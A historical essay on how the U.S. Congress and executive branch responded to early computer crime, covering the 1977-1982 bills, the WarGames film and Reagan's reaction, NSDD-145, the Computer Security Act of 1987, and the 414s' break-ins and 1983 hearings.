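# How Congress Responds to New Technology Threats: Hearings, WarGames, and the Making of Computer and AI Law

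## Congress, computer crime and WarGames: the background

Congress passed the first federal computer crime law in the United States, the Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the 1984 Act), in October 1984. Two years later it rewrote the law as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which is still the main federal statute against computer break-ins. On 3 June 1983, sixteen months before the 1984 Act passed, the Hollywood thriller *WarGames* opened, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. That summer the press exposed the 414s, young people from Milwaukee who had entered dozens of real computers by telephone, and congressional committees held televised hearings. Popular histories tend to reduce these events to a story in which a film frightened Washington into passing a law.

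That story leaves out the six years before the film, when members of Congress drafted and debated computer crime bills without passing them. The order of events also matters today because Congress is responding to artificial intelligence in a similar way. At AI hearings since 2023, members have brought up films, watched demonstrations and heard warnings of harms that have not yet happened. The results of the computer crime laws are already known.

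### How a bill moves, and how a problem gets noticed

Most bills in Congress never become law. After a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, it goes to the committee in that chamber that handles its subject. For criminal law, this is the Judiciary Committee. The committee usually hands the bill to a subcommittee, whose members may then hold a hearing to question invited witnesses. A hearing gathers evidence and publicity but does not enact the bill. If the members want to go further, they meet again to amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

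A bill that survives this normally comes out with a report in which the committee explains the bill's purpose. When the Senate Judiciary Committee recommended changes to the CFAA in 1996, its report included the bill's purpose and history, a section-by-section analysis, and a cost estimate. Judges may read such a report years later as evidence of what Congress meant. Then the whole chamber votes, the other chamber has to pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress, or the bill expires and its sponsor has to start again.

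Congressional committees face far more problems than they have time for, so it is often harder to explain why they took up a subject than why they voted as they did. Political scientists use the ideas of focusing events and framing to explain why a subject gets taken up. A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event, such as an oil spill, that moves a problem up lawmakers' agenda. Framing means presenting a problem so that certain causes, culprits and remedies stand out. If money disappears through a bank's computer, the loss can be framed as embezzlement, which calls for prosecution, or as careless management, which calls for better security. Both framings were present in Congress well before anyone there had seen *WarGames*.

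### The film and its two warnings

David Lightman, the hero of the film, is a bright, bored high school student in Seattle with a home computer and a modem, a device that lets computers exchange data over an ordinary telephone line. He gets into the school district's computer with a password he found on a list in the school office, and changes his grades. Later he tries to reach the computer of a games company in Sunnyvale, California. He does not know its number, so he sets his own computer to dial every number in the town and record the ones where a computer answers.

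One of these computers does not identify itself, but it offers a list of games that includes chess, checkers and "Global Thermonuclear War". David cannot get any further until two hacker friends explain that a back door is a private password programmers leave in a system so they can get back in. He finds out that the programmer was Stephen Falken, an early artificial intelligence researcher, and guesses that the password is the name of Falken's dead son, Joshua.

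The computer, WOPR, turns out to belong to NORAD, the command that watches for a missile attack on North America. The military has recently put it in control of the missiles because many launch officers would not turn their keys in a surprise drill. David starts a game as the Soviet side. WOPR cannot tell a simulation from a war. It fills NORAD's screens with nonexistent Soviet bombers and submarines, and when the generals decline to retaliate, it starts working out the launch codes itself. Falken and David stop it by making it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

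This plot contains two independent warnings. One is that an outsider with a telephone line, a cheap computer and some patience can enter systems that their owners believe are closed. The other is that the decision to launch nuclear weapons should not be left to a machine. WOPR would be dangerous even if nobody outside the base could reach it, and David could have done plenty of damage by breaking into a computer that controlled no missiles.

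Criminal law can address only the first warning. It can forbid David to dial in, but the officials who automate the missiles commit no crime in the film, and no computer crime statute would have changed that. David is also an unusual offender because, apart from changing grades, he only wants to play games. The people who had been asking Congress for a computer crime law were mostly concerned about employees who stole from their employers.

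### Ribicoff's bills and Nelson's statute

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut introduced the first of these bills, S. 1766, on 27 June 1977. The hearings, held on 21 and 22 June 1978, are recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Federal computer systems protection act* (1978). Auditors from the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, testified on the second day. GAO's summary of their testimony, *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1978 (S. 1766)* (1978), reports that about 62 percent of computer crimes against the government involved fraudulent input, meaning that somebody entered false records. The auditors blamed weak internal controls. The committee never reported the bill, as Taber, an IBM programmer and a critic of the whole effort, pointed out in an article on its successor.

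That successor was S. 240, a nearly identical bill that Ribicoff introduced in January 1979. It would have made it a federal crime to use, for fraud or other illegal purposes, the computers of the federal government, of certain financial institutions, or of any business that affected interstate commerce, which includes most businesses of any size. *Why We Need Computer Crime Legislation* (Bequai, 1980) defended the bill, which carried penalties of up to five years in prison and fines of up to $50,000. But at a hearing on 28 February 1980, according to the abstract of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Systems Protection Act of 1979, S. 240* (1980), Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah counted 40 sections of the federal code that prosecutors could already apply to computer abuse, and worried about moving work from the states to the federal government. Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada asked whether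 so rare a crime needed a law, and whether the bill confused the instrument of a crime with the crime itself.

The witnesses that day were Colorado's attorney general, a professor of computer science, a programmer and an officer of the national association of district attorneys. All had reservations similar to the senators'. According to a second summary of the U.S. Senate (1980) testimony, the attorney general wanted to limit the bill to computers that the federal government used exclusively for its own purposes. S. 240 also died in committee.

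Florida moved faster. Bill Nelson, then a state legislator, wrote the first state computer crime statute, which took effect in August 1978. At a 1982 hearing, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984), Nelson, by then a congressman, recalled that the Florida legislators had "hardly any statistics" and were "going a lot on blind faith". He had sponsored a state racketeering law the year before the computer crime law, and had learned from it that prosecutors do better with an offense written for the specific crime they are fighting. He expected the same to be true of computer crime.

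The Florida statute had been little used by September 1982. Nelson's office telephoned the state attorneys in Florida's ten largest judicial circuits and found two cases. In one, a payroll clerk in Polk County had used a computer to take money from a construction company. Prosecutors charged the clerk under both the ordinary theft law and the computer law, but the clerk pleaded guilty, so no court tested the computer law. The other case, in which a disgruntled employee had crippled a company's computer, was still under investigation. A prosecutor in Duval County had handled about a dozen computer-assisted crimes against large companies and charged every one as grand theft, fearing that a defendant would challenge the computer law as unconstitutional. The attorneys all praised the law, but they said that few victims complained and that the theft law covered most of the cases they did receive.

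Nelson took the idea to Congress, introducing H.R. 3970 on 18 June 1981. The bill had the same scope as Ribicoff's second bill.

### The hearing of 23 September 1982

H.R. 3970 went to the House Judiciary Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights. Its chairman, Don Edwards of California, opened a hearing whose purpose he called "primarily educational". The printed transcript lists Edwards as the only one of the subcommittee's seven members present. The only other representative listed is Nelson, who did not belong to the committee. They interrupted the hearing three times for business on the House floor.

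Roger Olsen, a deputy assistant attorney general, spoke for the Justice Department. The department's statisticians had just studied crime in electronic funds transfer and concluded that no valid data on its extent existed. Since there were no statistics on computer crime in general either, Olsen said, he could not "in all candor, represent that legislation in this area is clearly needed". He still saw merit in legislating, arguing that one misuse of a computer could do enormous harm and that the government might regret not having a suitable statute ready. The administration did not endorse Ribicoff's bill or any other, but Olsen described two possible designs. A narrow law would protect the computers of the federal government and of federally insured financial institutions, and a broad one would add any computer operating in or affecting interstate commerce.

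He argued that a law was needed because no federal offense dealt with computers as such. Prosecutors had to build a "theory of prosecution" out of laws meant for something else, fitting "the square peg of computer fraud into the round hole of theft". The most useful of these was the wire fraud statute, which punishes anyone who sends a message by wire, radio or television as part of a scheme to defraud, but only if the message travels in interstate or foreign commerce. The statute therefore did not cover a thief who used a telephone to steal from a computer in the same state, however much the thief took, if the call never left that state. Olsen gave two examples.

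The first was Bertram Seidlitz. *United States of America, Appellee, v. Bertram E. Seidlitz, Appellant* (Field, 1978), the federal appeals court's opinion, gives the facts of his case. In 1975 Seidlitz spent six months as deputy project director at Optimum Systems, a company that ran a computer center in Rockville, Maryland, for the Federal Energy Administration. He was responsible for the system's security. The agency's staff around the country reached the computers by telephone. They dialed an unpublished number, connected a terminal to the line and typed an access code that included their initials. Seidlitz resigned in June and went back to his own computer firm in Alexandria, Virginia.

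On 30 December a specialist at the center displayed the initials of everyone using a program called WYLBUR. They included those of his supervisor, who was standing nearby and not using the computer. The company found that somebody outside was copying WYLBUR's source code, the version of a program that people can read. The next day it switched on a feature that recorded the intruder's commands, and the telephone company traced the calls on both days to Seidlitz's office. The FBI later found about 40 rolls of paper there with the code printed on them. Seidlitz said he had only meant to show the company how poor its security was, but the jury did not believe him and convicted him on two counts of wire fraud. Field, upholding the convictions, wrote that Seidlitz had intruded "as effectively as if he had broken into the Rockville facility".

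Seven years before *WarGames*, a real intruder dialed into a computer that did government work and typed in somebody else's code. He had recently been an authorized user of the system, so he did not have to search for the number or guess at a back door.

Olsen said that only two of the roughly fifty calls Seidlitz made to the computer had crossed a state line, and that without those two there would have been no basis for a federal prosecution. The court's opinion supports this. The indictment covered the calls of 30 and 31 December, which came from Virginia. Seidlitz lived in Lanham, Maryland, and investigators traced two more calls to his house in January. If he had made all his calls from home, the wire fraud statute would not have applied.

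The second example, Stanley Rifkin's theft from the Security Pacific National Bank in Los Angeles in October 1978, is weaker. According to Time's *The Ultimate Heist*, Rifkin, a computer consultant, talked his way into the bank's wire transfer room and learned the day's secret codes. Later that day he telephoned the room, gave a false name and had $10.2 million sent to an account at a New York bank. He spent most of it on Soviet diamonds. The bank didn't notice the theft until the FBI called eight days later.

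Olsen placed this case (spelled "Rivkin" in the transcript) in the California state courts, and said that federal prosecutors would have had difficulty if the money had stayed in one state. But the money had gone to New York, and the prosecution was federal. *Computer thief jailed* (1979), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, states that Rifkin pleaded guilty to two counts of wire fraud and was sentenced to eight years. There was also some doubt about whether the theft involved computers. Kenny Hayashi, a law student who appeared later that morning, had read the transcript of the guilty plea and told the subcommittee that the transfer was sent by a teletype machine that happened to be in the bank's computer room.

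Olsen had shown a real gap in the wire fraud statute, but the two men he cited had not escaped through it. Another witness, Susan Nycum, a California lawyer who had studied computer crime for 13 years, offered better evidence, which concerned property. She said the trial judge had dismissed a charge against Seidlitz of moving stolen property across state lines because electronic impulses passing from a computer to a terminal were not legally property. A California judge had reached a similar conclusion in 1972, in *People v. Ward*. Her colleague Donn Parker added a recent New York case, in which a judge let a man named Weg go because the state's law on theft of services did not cover computer time. A charge had failed in each of these cases, but Seidlitz still went to prison on the other counts, and the other two rulings concerned state law, which a federal statute would not fix.

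FBI officials supported a computer crime law more clearly than Olsen did. William Bayse, an assistant director, called one "appropriate and necessary". He counted about 40 federal statutes that might apply to a crime involving a computer, and thought a single one would save agents and prosecutors a good deal of trouble. He also expected Americans to own some 5 million home computers by 1985, many of which could be connected to the telephone network. But the FBI had little data on how common such crimes were. His colleague Floyd Clarke asked supervisors in the bureau's 59 field offices how many cases involving computers they had opened in the year to March 1982, and their estimate came to fewer than 100. Clarke could give no better figure. This lack of data was the best argument against the law, though it was partly due to the FBI counting its cases by statute when there was no computer crime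 statute.

Milton Wessel pressed that argument hardest. He was a former federal prosecutor who taught computer law at Columbia and was general counsel to a trade association of about 560 computer service companies. He said he had seen so little computer crime in 17 years that it was "almost the noise level". He asked for "hard data" before Congress created new crimes, because every new criminal law took away some freedom. He thought much of what people called computer crime was a management problem, and that a statute might even give careless managers an excuse.

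Wessel made fun of the figures in circulation. A government manual quoted FBI experts as saying that 1 percent of computer crimes were detected, that victims reported 14 percent of those, and that 3 percent of the reported cases ended in jail, so that one computer criminal in 22,000 went to prison. (The three percentages actually multiply out to about one in 24,000.) Nobody had ever produced a source for these percentages. Estimates of losses were no more reliable. Research at SRI International, a California institute, put the annual cost of computer abuse at $300 million and the average loss at $450,000. The General Accounting Office, looking only at federal programs, had found known losses totaling about $2.2 million, with an average of $44,110. Wessel granted that the two studies were not strictly comparable, but the tenfold difference in average loss still showed how unreliable the estimates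 were.

Even people at the hearing had trouble with basic facts. When Hayashi said there had been no prosecutions under the Florida statute, Nelson scolded him for relying on a law review article and said there had been two, one of them in progress in Polk County. According to his own staff's survey, however, the guilty plea was in Polk County and the open investigation was in Broward.

### Teenagers, and the word "authorized"

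Donn Parker, the researcher behind the SRI figures, had been the main witness for Nelson's statute in Tallahassee. He had files on more than 1,000 cases of computer abuse going back to 1958, but he agreed with Wessel that they were no basis for statistics. Although he favored a law, he admitted in his written statement that every prosecutor he had asked thought the existing statutes sufficient for all the computer crimes then known, though many found them hard to apply. He was troubled by how badly the charges fit the crimes. Two programmers in Philadelphia, for example, had used $144,000 worth of their employer's computer time for a private sheet music business. The federal prosecutor convicted them of mail fraud because they had advertised by mail. They were still bewildered when Parker met them in prison, and he doubted that such a conviction would deter other programmers.

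Parker then described offenders nobody else had mentioned, an "epidemic" of "juvenile system hackers", some of them 13 or 14 years old, who used home computers and school terminals to dial into the systems of businesses and universities. He called it technological trespassing. His description closely fits David Lightman, the teenage hacker in *WarGames*, which opened more than eight months later. Parker had no count of these teenagers either, but he hoped to begin a study. Edwards asked whether such trespassing was a crime in most states. Parker answered that it definitely was in California, but that he had not checked other states' computer crime laws or Nelson's bill.

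It was far from obvious whether Nelson's bill covered a boy who dialed into a computer, looked around and left. The phrases Nelson read from it at the hearing all concerned defrauding, embezzling, stealing or converting, and the boy would have done none of these unless his use of computer time counted.

Nelson also expected programmers to object that a law might stop them from playing with computers and inventing things, and he asked how to draw the line between authorized and unauthorized use. Nycum had already warned that some state laws depended on whether an act was authorized, while many companies had never told anybody what was allowed. She declined to propose wording and preferred that a national commission hear from programmers and users first. Parker thought it would be fairly straightforward to add words separating malicious unauthorized activity from the "exemplary" kind that leads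 to advances. The exchange ended unresolved after Nycum replied that Seidlitz had claimed his intrusion was for the company's own good, so the distinction would depend on the intruder's intent.

Parker and Nycum both wanted a federal statute, but they wanted the commission to examine the subject before Congress passed one. Wessel suggested a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that then advised Congress on science, and Edwards liked the idea. Edwards agreed that the data needed to legislate was not yet available. Earlier that morning, he had told the FBI's witnesses that a law would come "not in this Congress, I am sure". Nelson was already looking to the next Congress, which convened in January 1983, five months before WarGames reached cinemas.

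## The film, the White House and the 1984 computer security directive

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. The journalist Fred Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) describes the meeting, drawing on interviews and papers in the Reagan Library. Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while some lawmakers suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?"

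Vessey promised to look into it. A week later he told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that the question set off a series of memos and studies, which led 15 months later to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), an order on the security of government computers and telecommunications. A president can issue such a directive to the executive branch without a vote in Congress.

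The date of the screening is well documented. The War Zone's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously* (2019) traces it to the Reagan Library's list of films the president watched. Evidence for the conversation with Vessey depends much more on Kaplan. The Loop's *An oral history of how the movie ‘Wargames’ inspired Ronald Reagan* (2020), for example, takes the scene from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, so it is not an independent source.

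In Kaplan's account, Reagan asked whether somebody could break into the military's computers, but not about the film's other warning, the danger of leaving the launch decision to a machine. NSDD-145 does not cover that danger either.

### Willis Ware and the screenwriters

The warning about break-ins had originally come from an expert, Willis Ware, who headed the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. In April 1967 the Defense Department was preparing the ARPAnet, a forerunner of the internet that would let its laboratories and contractors share data. Ware wrote a paper that praised this aim but explained the risk. He wrote that security was not much of a problem as long as a computer sat alone in a closed room. Once many people could reach it from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could get in and look through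 secret files as well as ordinary ones.

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote *WarGames*, met Ware while working on the script. Kaplan dates the writing to 1980, though Lasker told Mel Magazine that most of the research took place in 1979. A hacker friend had told them about the automatic dialing their hero uses in the film to find NORAD's computer, but they doubted the military would leave such a computer on the public telephone network. Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND, so he called its public affairs office, which put him through to Ware.

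Ware had helped design the software for NORAD's real computer. He told Lasker and Parkes that the machine was officially closed to outsiders, but that some officers liked to work from home on weekends and left a port open, so anyone who dialed the right number could get in. Reassured, the writers kept the idea.

Vessey gave Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. According to Kaplan, Latham knew that the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and he reasoned that those countries could someday break into American systems. He was also an old friend of Ware, who had served on the NSA's scientific advisory board.

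Vessey's answer was a less independent check on the film than it looks, because Ware had advised both the screenwriters and, over the years, Latham, the official who judged their plot. Latham had separate evidence, though, from the NSA's own break-ins. But the government had that evidence before June 1983, and in Kaplan's account Ware's concern reached the top of the government only because of the film. Ware testified to Congress that autumn.

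### When the revision began

Presidents had dealt with a related problem before. On 12 January 1977, Gerald Ford's staff sent him a memorandum, *Securing U.S. Telecommunications* (White House, 1977). His counsel's office wanted the security program explained carefully to Congress and the public, so that people would not think the military and the intelligence agencies were threatening their privacy.

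Jimmy Carter's Presidential Directive 24 (PD-24) followed on 16 November 1977. A CIA comparison of PD-24 with its proposed replacement describes PD-24 as mainly meant to protect messages sent by microwave radio, which an eavesdropper can pick up. The directive also provided for a group of officials who could stop the Soviet Union from buying or leasing buildings suitable for eavesdropping. PD-24 did not specifically address computers. The NSA had one of the ten votes on the committee that ran the policy, and each department organized its own communications security.

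In October 1983 the General Accounting Office (GAO) told a House subcommittee that the National Security Council, the president's foreign and defense policy staff, was reviewing PD-24. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) repeats this and adds that the revision was still pending when congressional researchers asked again. The testimony does not show that the review was already under way when Reagan saw the film.

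An earlier date appears in a CIA routing note filed with an early draft of the new directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff convened a small group to rewrite PD-24. The group first met on 29 August 1983, seven weeks before GAO testified and nearly twelve weeks after Reagan questioned Vessey. The NSA already had a draft ready for that meeting, so somebody there must have started earlier, but the note gives no date for that work. The documents therefore do not establish that the review began before the film.

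The draft also extended the policy to computers, which the CIA officer who wrote the note considered a significant and controversial change. The best support in the documents for Kaplan's account is that this main addition to PD-24 covered the subject Reagan had asked about and appeared within three months of his question.

However, neither these papers nor the signed directive mentions *WarGames*. The published text of the directive omits a paragraph, but a draft has a passage in the same place about foreign governments buying property. The lack of any mention is weak evidence against Kaplan's account, since an official on the working group might never have heard what Reagan said to Vessey, and a formal directive would be unlikely to cite a film.

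CIA notes from December 1983 to February 1984 record that the agency's deputy director got computers removed from the draft directive, limiting it to communications. The NSA then wrote another draft, which according to one of the notes contained "all the things we were against in the earlier version". The CIA could hardly have gotten computers removed within eight months if everyone involved had seen the directive as the answer to the president's question about computer break-ins.

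GAO officials later spoke to people who had drafted the directive. Warren Reed (1985) told the House subcommittee in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145* that the drafters remembered "an uphill struggle" to get it issued at all. He attributed the directive to the Defense Department and did not mention the film either.

The NSA had its own reasons to persist. It had housed the Defense Department's computer security center since 1981, so it already had staff and a mission in the field. In a memorandum of 9 November, *Computer Security Within NSA* (1983), the director told employees that a "recent wave of publicity" made this an opportune time to reaffirm that mission. By then the publicity included the 414s and the autumn's congressional hearings. Foreign eavesdropping was also still a separate concern. Eight days later the White House issued *Security of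 Communications Systems Used by Key Government Officials* (1983), which ordered secure telephones for senior officials because foreign intelligence services could intercept their calls.

The film probably prompted Reagan's question, and it may have led to the revision of PD-24. But the NSA wrote the draft that added computers to the policy, and it restored them after the CIA objected. The agency had already been working on computer security for two years when *WarGames* opened.

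### What the directive ordered

The other intelligence agencies were alarmed at how much power the drafts gave the NSA. In a critique dated 7 February 1984, the CIA warned that, with word processors spreading so fast, the Secretary of Defense would become responsible for "all Government information processing" and departments would lose the right to buy their own computers. The CIA also questioned whether a military agency could lawfully protect information that did not belong to the government, and wanted the Attorney General to look into it. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* raised the same legal question.

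Some of the resistance came from inside the Defense Department, although the department stood to gain. On 10 April 1984 Lieutenant General James Williams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, urged the Secretary of Defense not to agree to the intended final draft. A CIA memorandum about his letter (1984) criticized the draft for concentrating "initially" on telecommunications and leaving open what would happen when attention shifted to computers.

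The directive did become narrower between draft and signing. The White House's undated draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, covered unclassified government information whose loss could harm "the national interest or the rights of US persons". The signed version covered only information whose loss could harm national security. The draft also had the NSA prepare a combined security budget for the whole government, while the signed version only let it review the figures and recommend alternatives.

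Reagan signed NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984. It required government agencies to secure any system handling classified information, and to protect systems with sensitive but unclassified information in proportion to the threat and to the damage a loss could do to national security. It offered private companies encouragement, advice and, where appropriate, help. The directive created no crimes, as Congress was dealing with those separately in its computer crime bills.

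The directive set up a top-level steering group of senior officials, including the Secretaries of State and Defense, under the president's national security adviser. A larger committee would write the detailed policies. The assistant secretary of defense for command, control, communications and intelligence chaired this committee, and Reed counted 10 Defense Department members among its 22. The Secretary of Defense would carry out the policies, with the director of the NSA acting for him as "national manager".

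The national manager could examine government systems for weaknesses, approve all standards and equipment for protecting them, and review what agencies spent on security. But the NSA had to tell the head of an agency before monitoring its systems, and needed permission to examine its facilities. Kaplan overstates the directive when he says it put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including business and personal ones.

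### Congress and the NSA

Members of Congress had themselves asked for stronger central direction. In its April 1984 report, the House subcommittee complained that nobody was clearly in charge of federal computer security. It suggested that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the president, could create a center to help them with unclassified data. The subcommittee thought the office could do this by expanding the role of the Defense Department's computer security center, housed at the NSA, or by building a civilian version.

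When Reed testified in June 1985, he called NSDD-145 "a positive step", but he worried about its coverage of sensitive, unclassified information, which it did not define. A broad definition could include the Transportation Department's records of hazardous materials, flight safety data and the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy. The directive also conflicted with existing law. Congress had given responsibilities for federal computing to the Office of Management and Budget and the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, but the bureau would now have to submit security standards to the steering group for approval.

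Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, also objected to the presidential order because it blurred the line between foreign intelligence and domestic affairs. Kaplan points out that the NSA existed to intercept foreign communications and that the law barred it from spying on Americans.

Security measures also risked limiting public access to information, as Milton Socolar (1987) told Brooks's committee on behalf of GAO in *The Computer Security Act of 1987*. Labeling a database sensitive would lead to security measures that Socolar thought would inevitably restrict access, even for people who had used the data freely until then, although the label itself did not determine who could use it. He doubted that an arrangement led by the Defense Department and the NSA would give enough weight to the public's interest in open information.

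The administration made this fear more credible. At a hearing in September 1985, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the new committee assured members that the directive was only about national security. Thirteen months later, the Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Socolar told the committee that the policy's definition of "sensitive" extended to "other federal government interests", including economic, agricultural and law enforcement information and personal data citizens had given the government. The American Civil Liberties Union warned of a "militarization of the flow of scientific information". The Information Industry Association asked the Secretary of Defense to withdraw the policy because Pentagon controls would hurt companies that sold information.

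Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, whose bill number, H.R. 145, matched the directive's. Congress agreed that the government needed to protect sensitive unclassified data, but gave the National Bureau of Standards the final say over how. The bureau would write standards and guidelines, and the Secretary of Commerce could make them binding on federal agencies. Agencies with sensitive systems had to draw up security plans and train their staff. The bureau could use the NSA's technical expertise, but no longer needed the NSA's approval for its standards for these systems. Classified information and certain other defense-related information stayed outside the bureau's control.

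Socolar supported the bill, though he warned that the bureau would need to become much more capable to do the job. He also wanted the bill to protect the public's rights under the Freedom of Information Act and require agencies to announce in advance that they planned to label a system sensitive. According to the Congressional Record's index entry *Computer Security Act*, Latham and the NSA's director, William Odom, testified on the bill in February 1987, and the House debated it on 22 June.

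Reagan signed the Act in January 1988. NSDD-145 lasted until 5 July 1990, when the president signed a revised version, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

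## The 1983 hearings on teenage computer intruders

While officials drafted NSDD-145 in private, congressional committees held public hearings on computer break-ins. On 14 July 1983, six weeks after *WarGames* opened, a House small business subcommittee held a hearing on a bill by Ron Wyden of Oregon to set up a task force on computer crime against small companies. The U.S. House of Representatives published the hearing as *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act, H.R. 3075* (1983). Four weeks later, on 11 August, the 414s made the news when the public learned that outsiders had gotten into a computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons research lab in New Mexico. On 26 September one of the 414s, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, testified before another House subcommittee in front of television cameras.

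### What the 414s did

Several of the 414s met in Milwaukee in an Explorer Scout group sponsored by IBM. The Explorers were a branch of the Boy Scouts for older teenagers. One member of the 414s, Timothy Winslow, recalled in *I hacked into a nuclear facility in the '80s. You're welcome* (2015) that he had first seen a computer terminal in junior high school. In 1982 he bought a kit computer and put it together in a friend's basement. Street gangs had scratched numbers such as 1-9 and 2-7 into the tables of a local park, so the friends jokingly named their own gang after Milwaukee's telephone area code.

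The teenagers reached distant computers through Telenet, a commercial network to which many organizations had connected their machines. Every computer on the network had a numeric address, like a telephone number. Most of these addresses were supposed to be private, but somebody who knew the network well could find many of them anyway, as Murphy explained in *Telecommunications Talk* (1984), a column in the magazine Creative Computing.

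Then they had to log in. Manufacturers delivered computers with standard passwords, such as "system", "service" or "test", so that engineers could install the machines, and printed these passwords in the manuals. Owners were supposed to change the passwords afterwards, but many never did, so those in one manual could open computers all over the country. John Sauls, the FBI agent in Milwaukee who investigated the group, told the Associated Press (2015) that the scouts were "not especially talented" and had received such manuals along with their lessons.

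On the evening of 9 May 1983, John Davis, a Los Alamos employee working from home, got a message from a user called "DEMO". According to Kalat's *Nervous System*, DEMO seemed unsure what computer he was on and wanted to know what games it had. A laboratory memo of 10 May about unauthorized users supports the date. It is included in MuckRock's *414 hack of Los Alamos* (2019), a collection of documents released after a public records request. *WarGames* opened more than three weeks after the message.

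The break-in at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York was more frightening, because the computer monitored radiation treatment for 250 patients. Time's *Computers*, a news story from that August, gives the hospital's account. One Friday morning in June, the systems manager, Chen Chui, found that the machine had failed overnight. A file of billing records worth about $1,500 was missing, and five unapproved accounts now had passwords. Chui deleted the accounts and gave new passwords to everyone allowed to change patient records. After the weekend he discovered that the intruder had installed a program that passed on users' passwords as they typed them. Chui left messages on the system asking the intruder to call and help repair the damage. About an hour later somebody telephoned to apologize, but would not say how he had gotten in. Over the next two months the computer received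 about 20 more such calls.

Kalat dates this break-in to 3 June, the day the film opened. He adds that the intruders erased the billing records by accident while trying to delete the log of their activity.

It is hard to say how serious the break-ins were. A hospital spokeswoman told Murphy that the computer had been down for only five minutes and that therapists used the program to double-check their doses. Patrick, interviewed in *Confessions of a teenage hacker* (Combs, 2025), called the reports of the time "wildly exaggerated" and remembered destroying only some billing records. None of these accounts mentions harm to a patient. But the program that captured passwords does not fit well with Winslow's recollection that the group was "just looking around and playing games". The number of break-ins is also uncertain. Winslow remembers about a dozen computers, and Combs gives about 60. According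 to Time, federal authorities in August 1983 were investigating seven members of the group, aged 15 to 22, over break-ins to dozens of computers.

Reporters connected the 414s with the film immediately. Time mentioned "the Sloan-Kettering caper" and "this summer's hit movie" in the same sentence, and a television interview preserved in *1983 TV News Video* (2010) used the 414s to ask whether the plot of *WarGames* was possible. According to *WarGames* (Goldman and Vogt, 2011), an article for the radio program On the Media, some news reports claimed that the group was imitating the film, although the break-ins had started well before its release. The mistake was understandable, because the Sloan-Kettering and Los Alamos intrusions both seemed to follow the film. Sloan-Kettering had noticed its intruder in June, and Murphy, in an issue dated January 1984, still placed the Los Alamos intrusion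 in late June.

Mike Hoback, who ran an electronic bulletin board in Milwaukee and knew the group, had also told Murphy about an earlier incident. Hoback said that about a year before the headlines, one of the 414s had seriously damaged files at the Milwaukee School of Engineering, and the boy's parents had paid the school around $3,000.

Patrick became the group's spokesman because he was under 18 and unlikely to face prosecution. His family's lawyer negotiated immunity for him, according to Kalat. He appeared on Good Morning America, the Today show and CNN's Crossfire, and Newsweek put him on the cover of its 5 September issue. He told Combs that testifying before Congress was the most stressful part of it all.

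### Neal Patrick and the nuclear laboratory

Dan Glickman of Kansas chaired the Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials, part of the House Committee on Science and Technology. He planned three days of hearings on computer security and privacy. He planned to hear from Patrick and a group of security experts on the first day, federal agencies on the second, and banks, manufacturers and other companies on the third.

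Only one subcommittee member attended the 1982 hearing on Nelson's bill. At Glickman's first session, Geoffrey Goodfellow, a computer scientist and witness, counted at least 16 video cameras. Reporters filled the rest of the room, and somebody told him that CNN was carrying the session live. He described the scene that evening in *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983), a message to several electronic mailing lists.

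Glickman opened by complaining that the owners of important computers had in some cases neglected "the electronic equivalent of locking the door". The subcommittee also showed a short clip from *WarGames*. In its April 1984 report, the House Committee on Science and Technology said the clip illustrated how easily an unauthorized user could get into a computer. The film's hero gets in with a password stolen from his school, but Patrick, the first witness, told the members that stealing a password was often unnecessary.

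He explained that the passwords in the manufacturers' manuals were well known and worked on large numbers of computers. The 414s collected others from electronic bulletin boards, where hackers traded them. He said the group would find it virtually impossible to get in if owners changed the standard passwords, and that a computer might need more than ten years to find a long password by trial and error. He thought common sense would prevent most break-ins without "million-dollar security measures".

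Patrick also disclosed that the intruders at Los Alamos had created an account named "Joshua", after the password in *WarGames*, so that they could come back. Unless somebody had told them the plot in advance, they must have chosen the name after the film opened, when the group had already been inside the laboratory's computer for weeks. The film had some influence on the 414s but did not give them the idea of breaking in.

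In the best-known exchange of the hearings, Bill Nelson, a member of the full committee, asked Patrick when he had first questioned "the ethical propriety of what you were doing". Patrick answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." Later accounts changed the wording and the setting. The Associated Press reported that a senator asked the question before a Senate subcommittee, and Combs quotes Patrick as saying he knew he was doing wrong "when the FBI showed up". The committee's report is the better source because it cites the page of the printed transcript.

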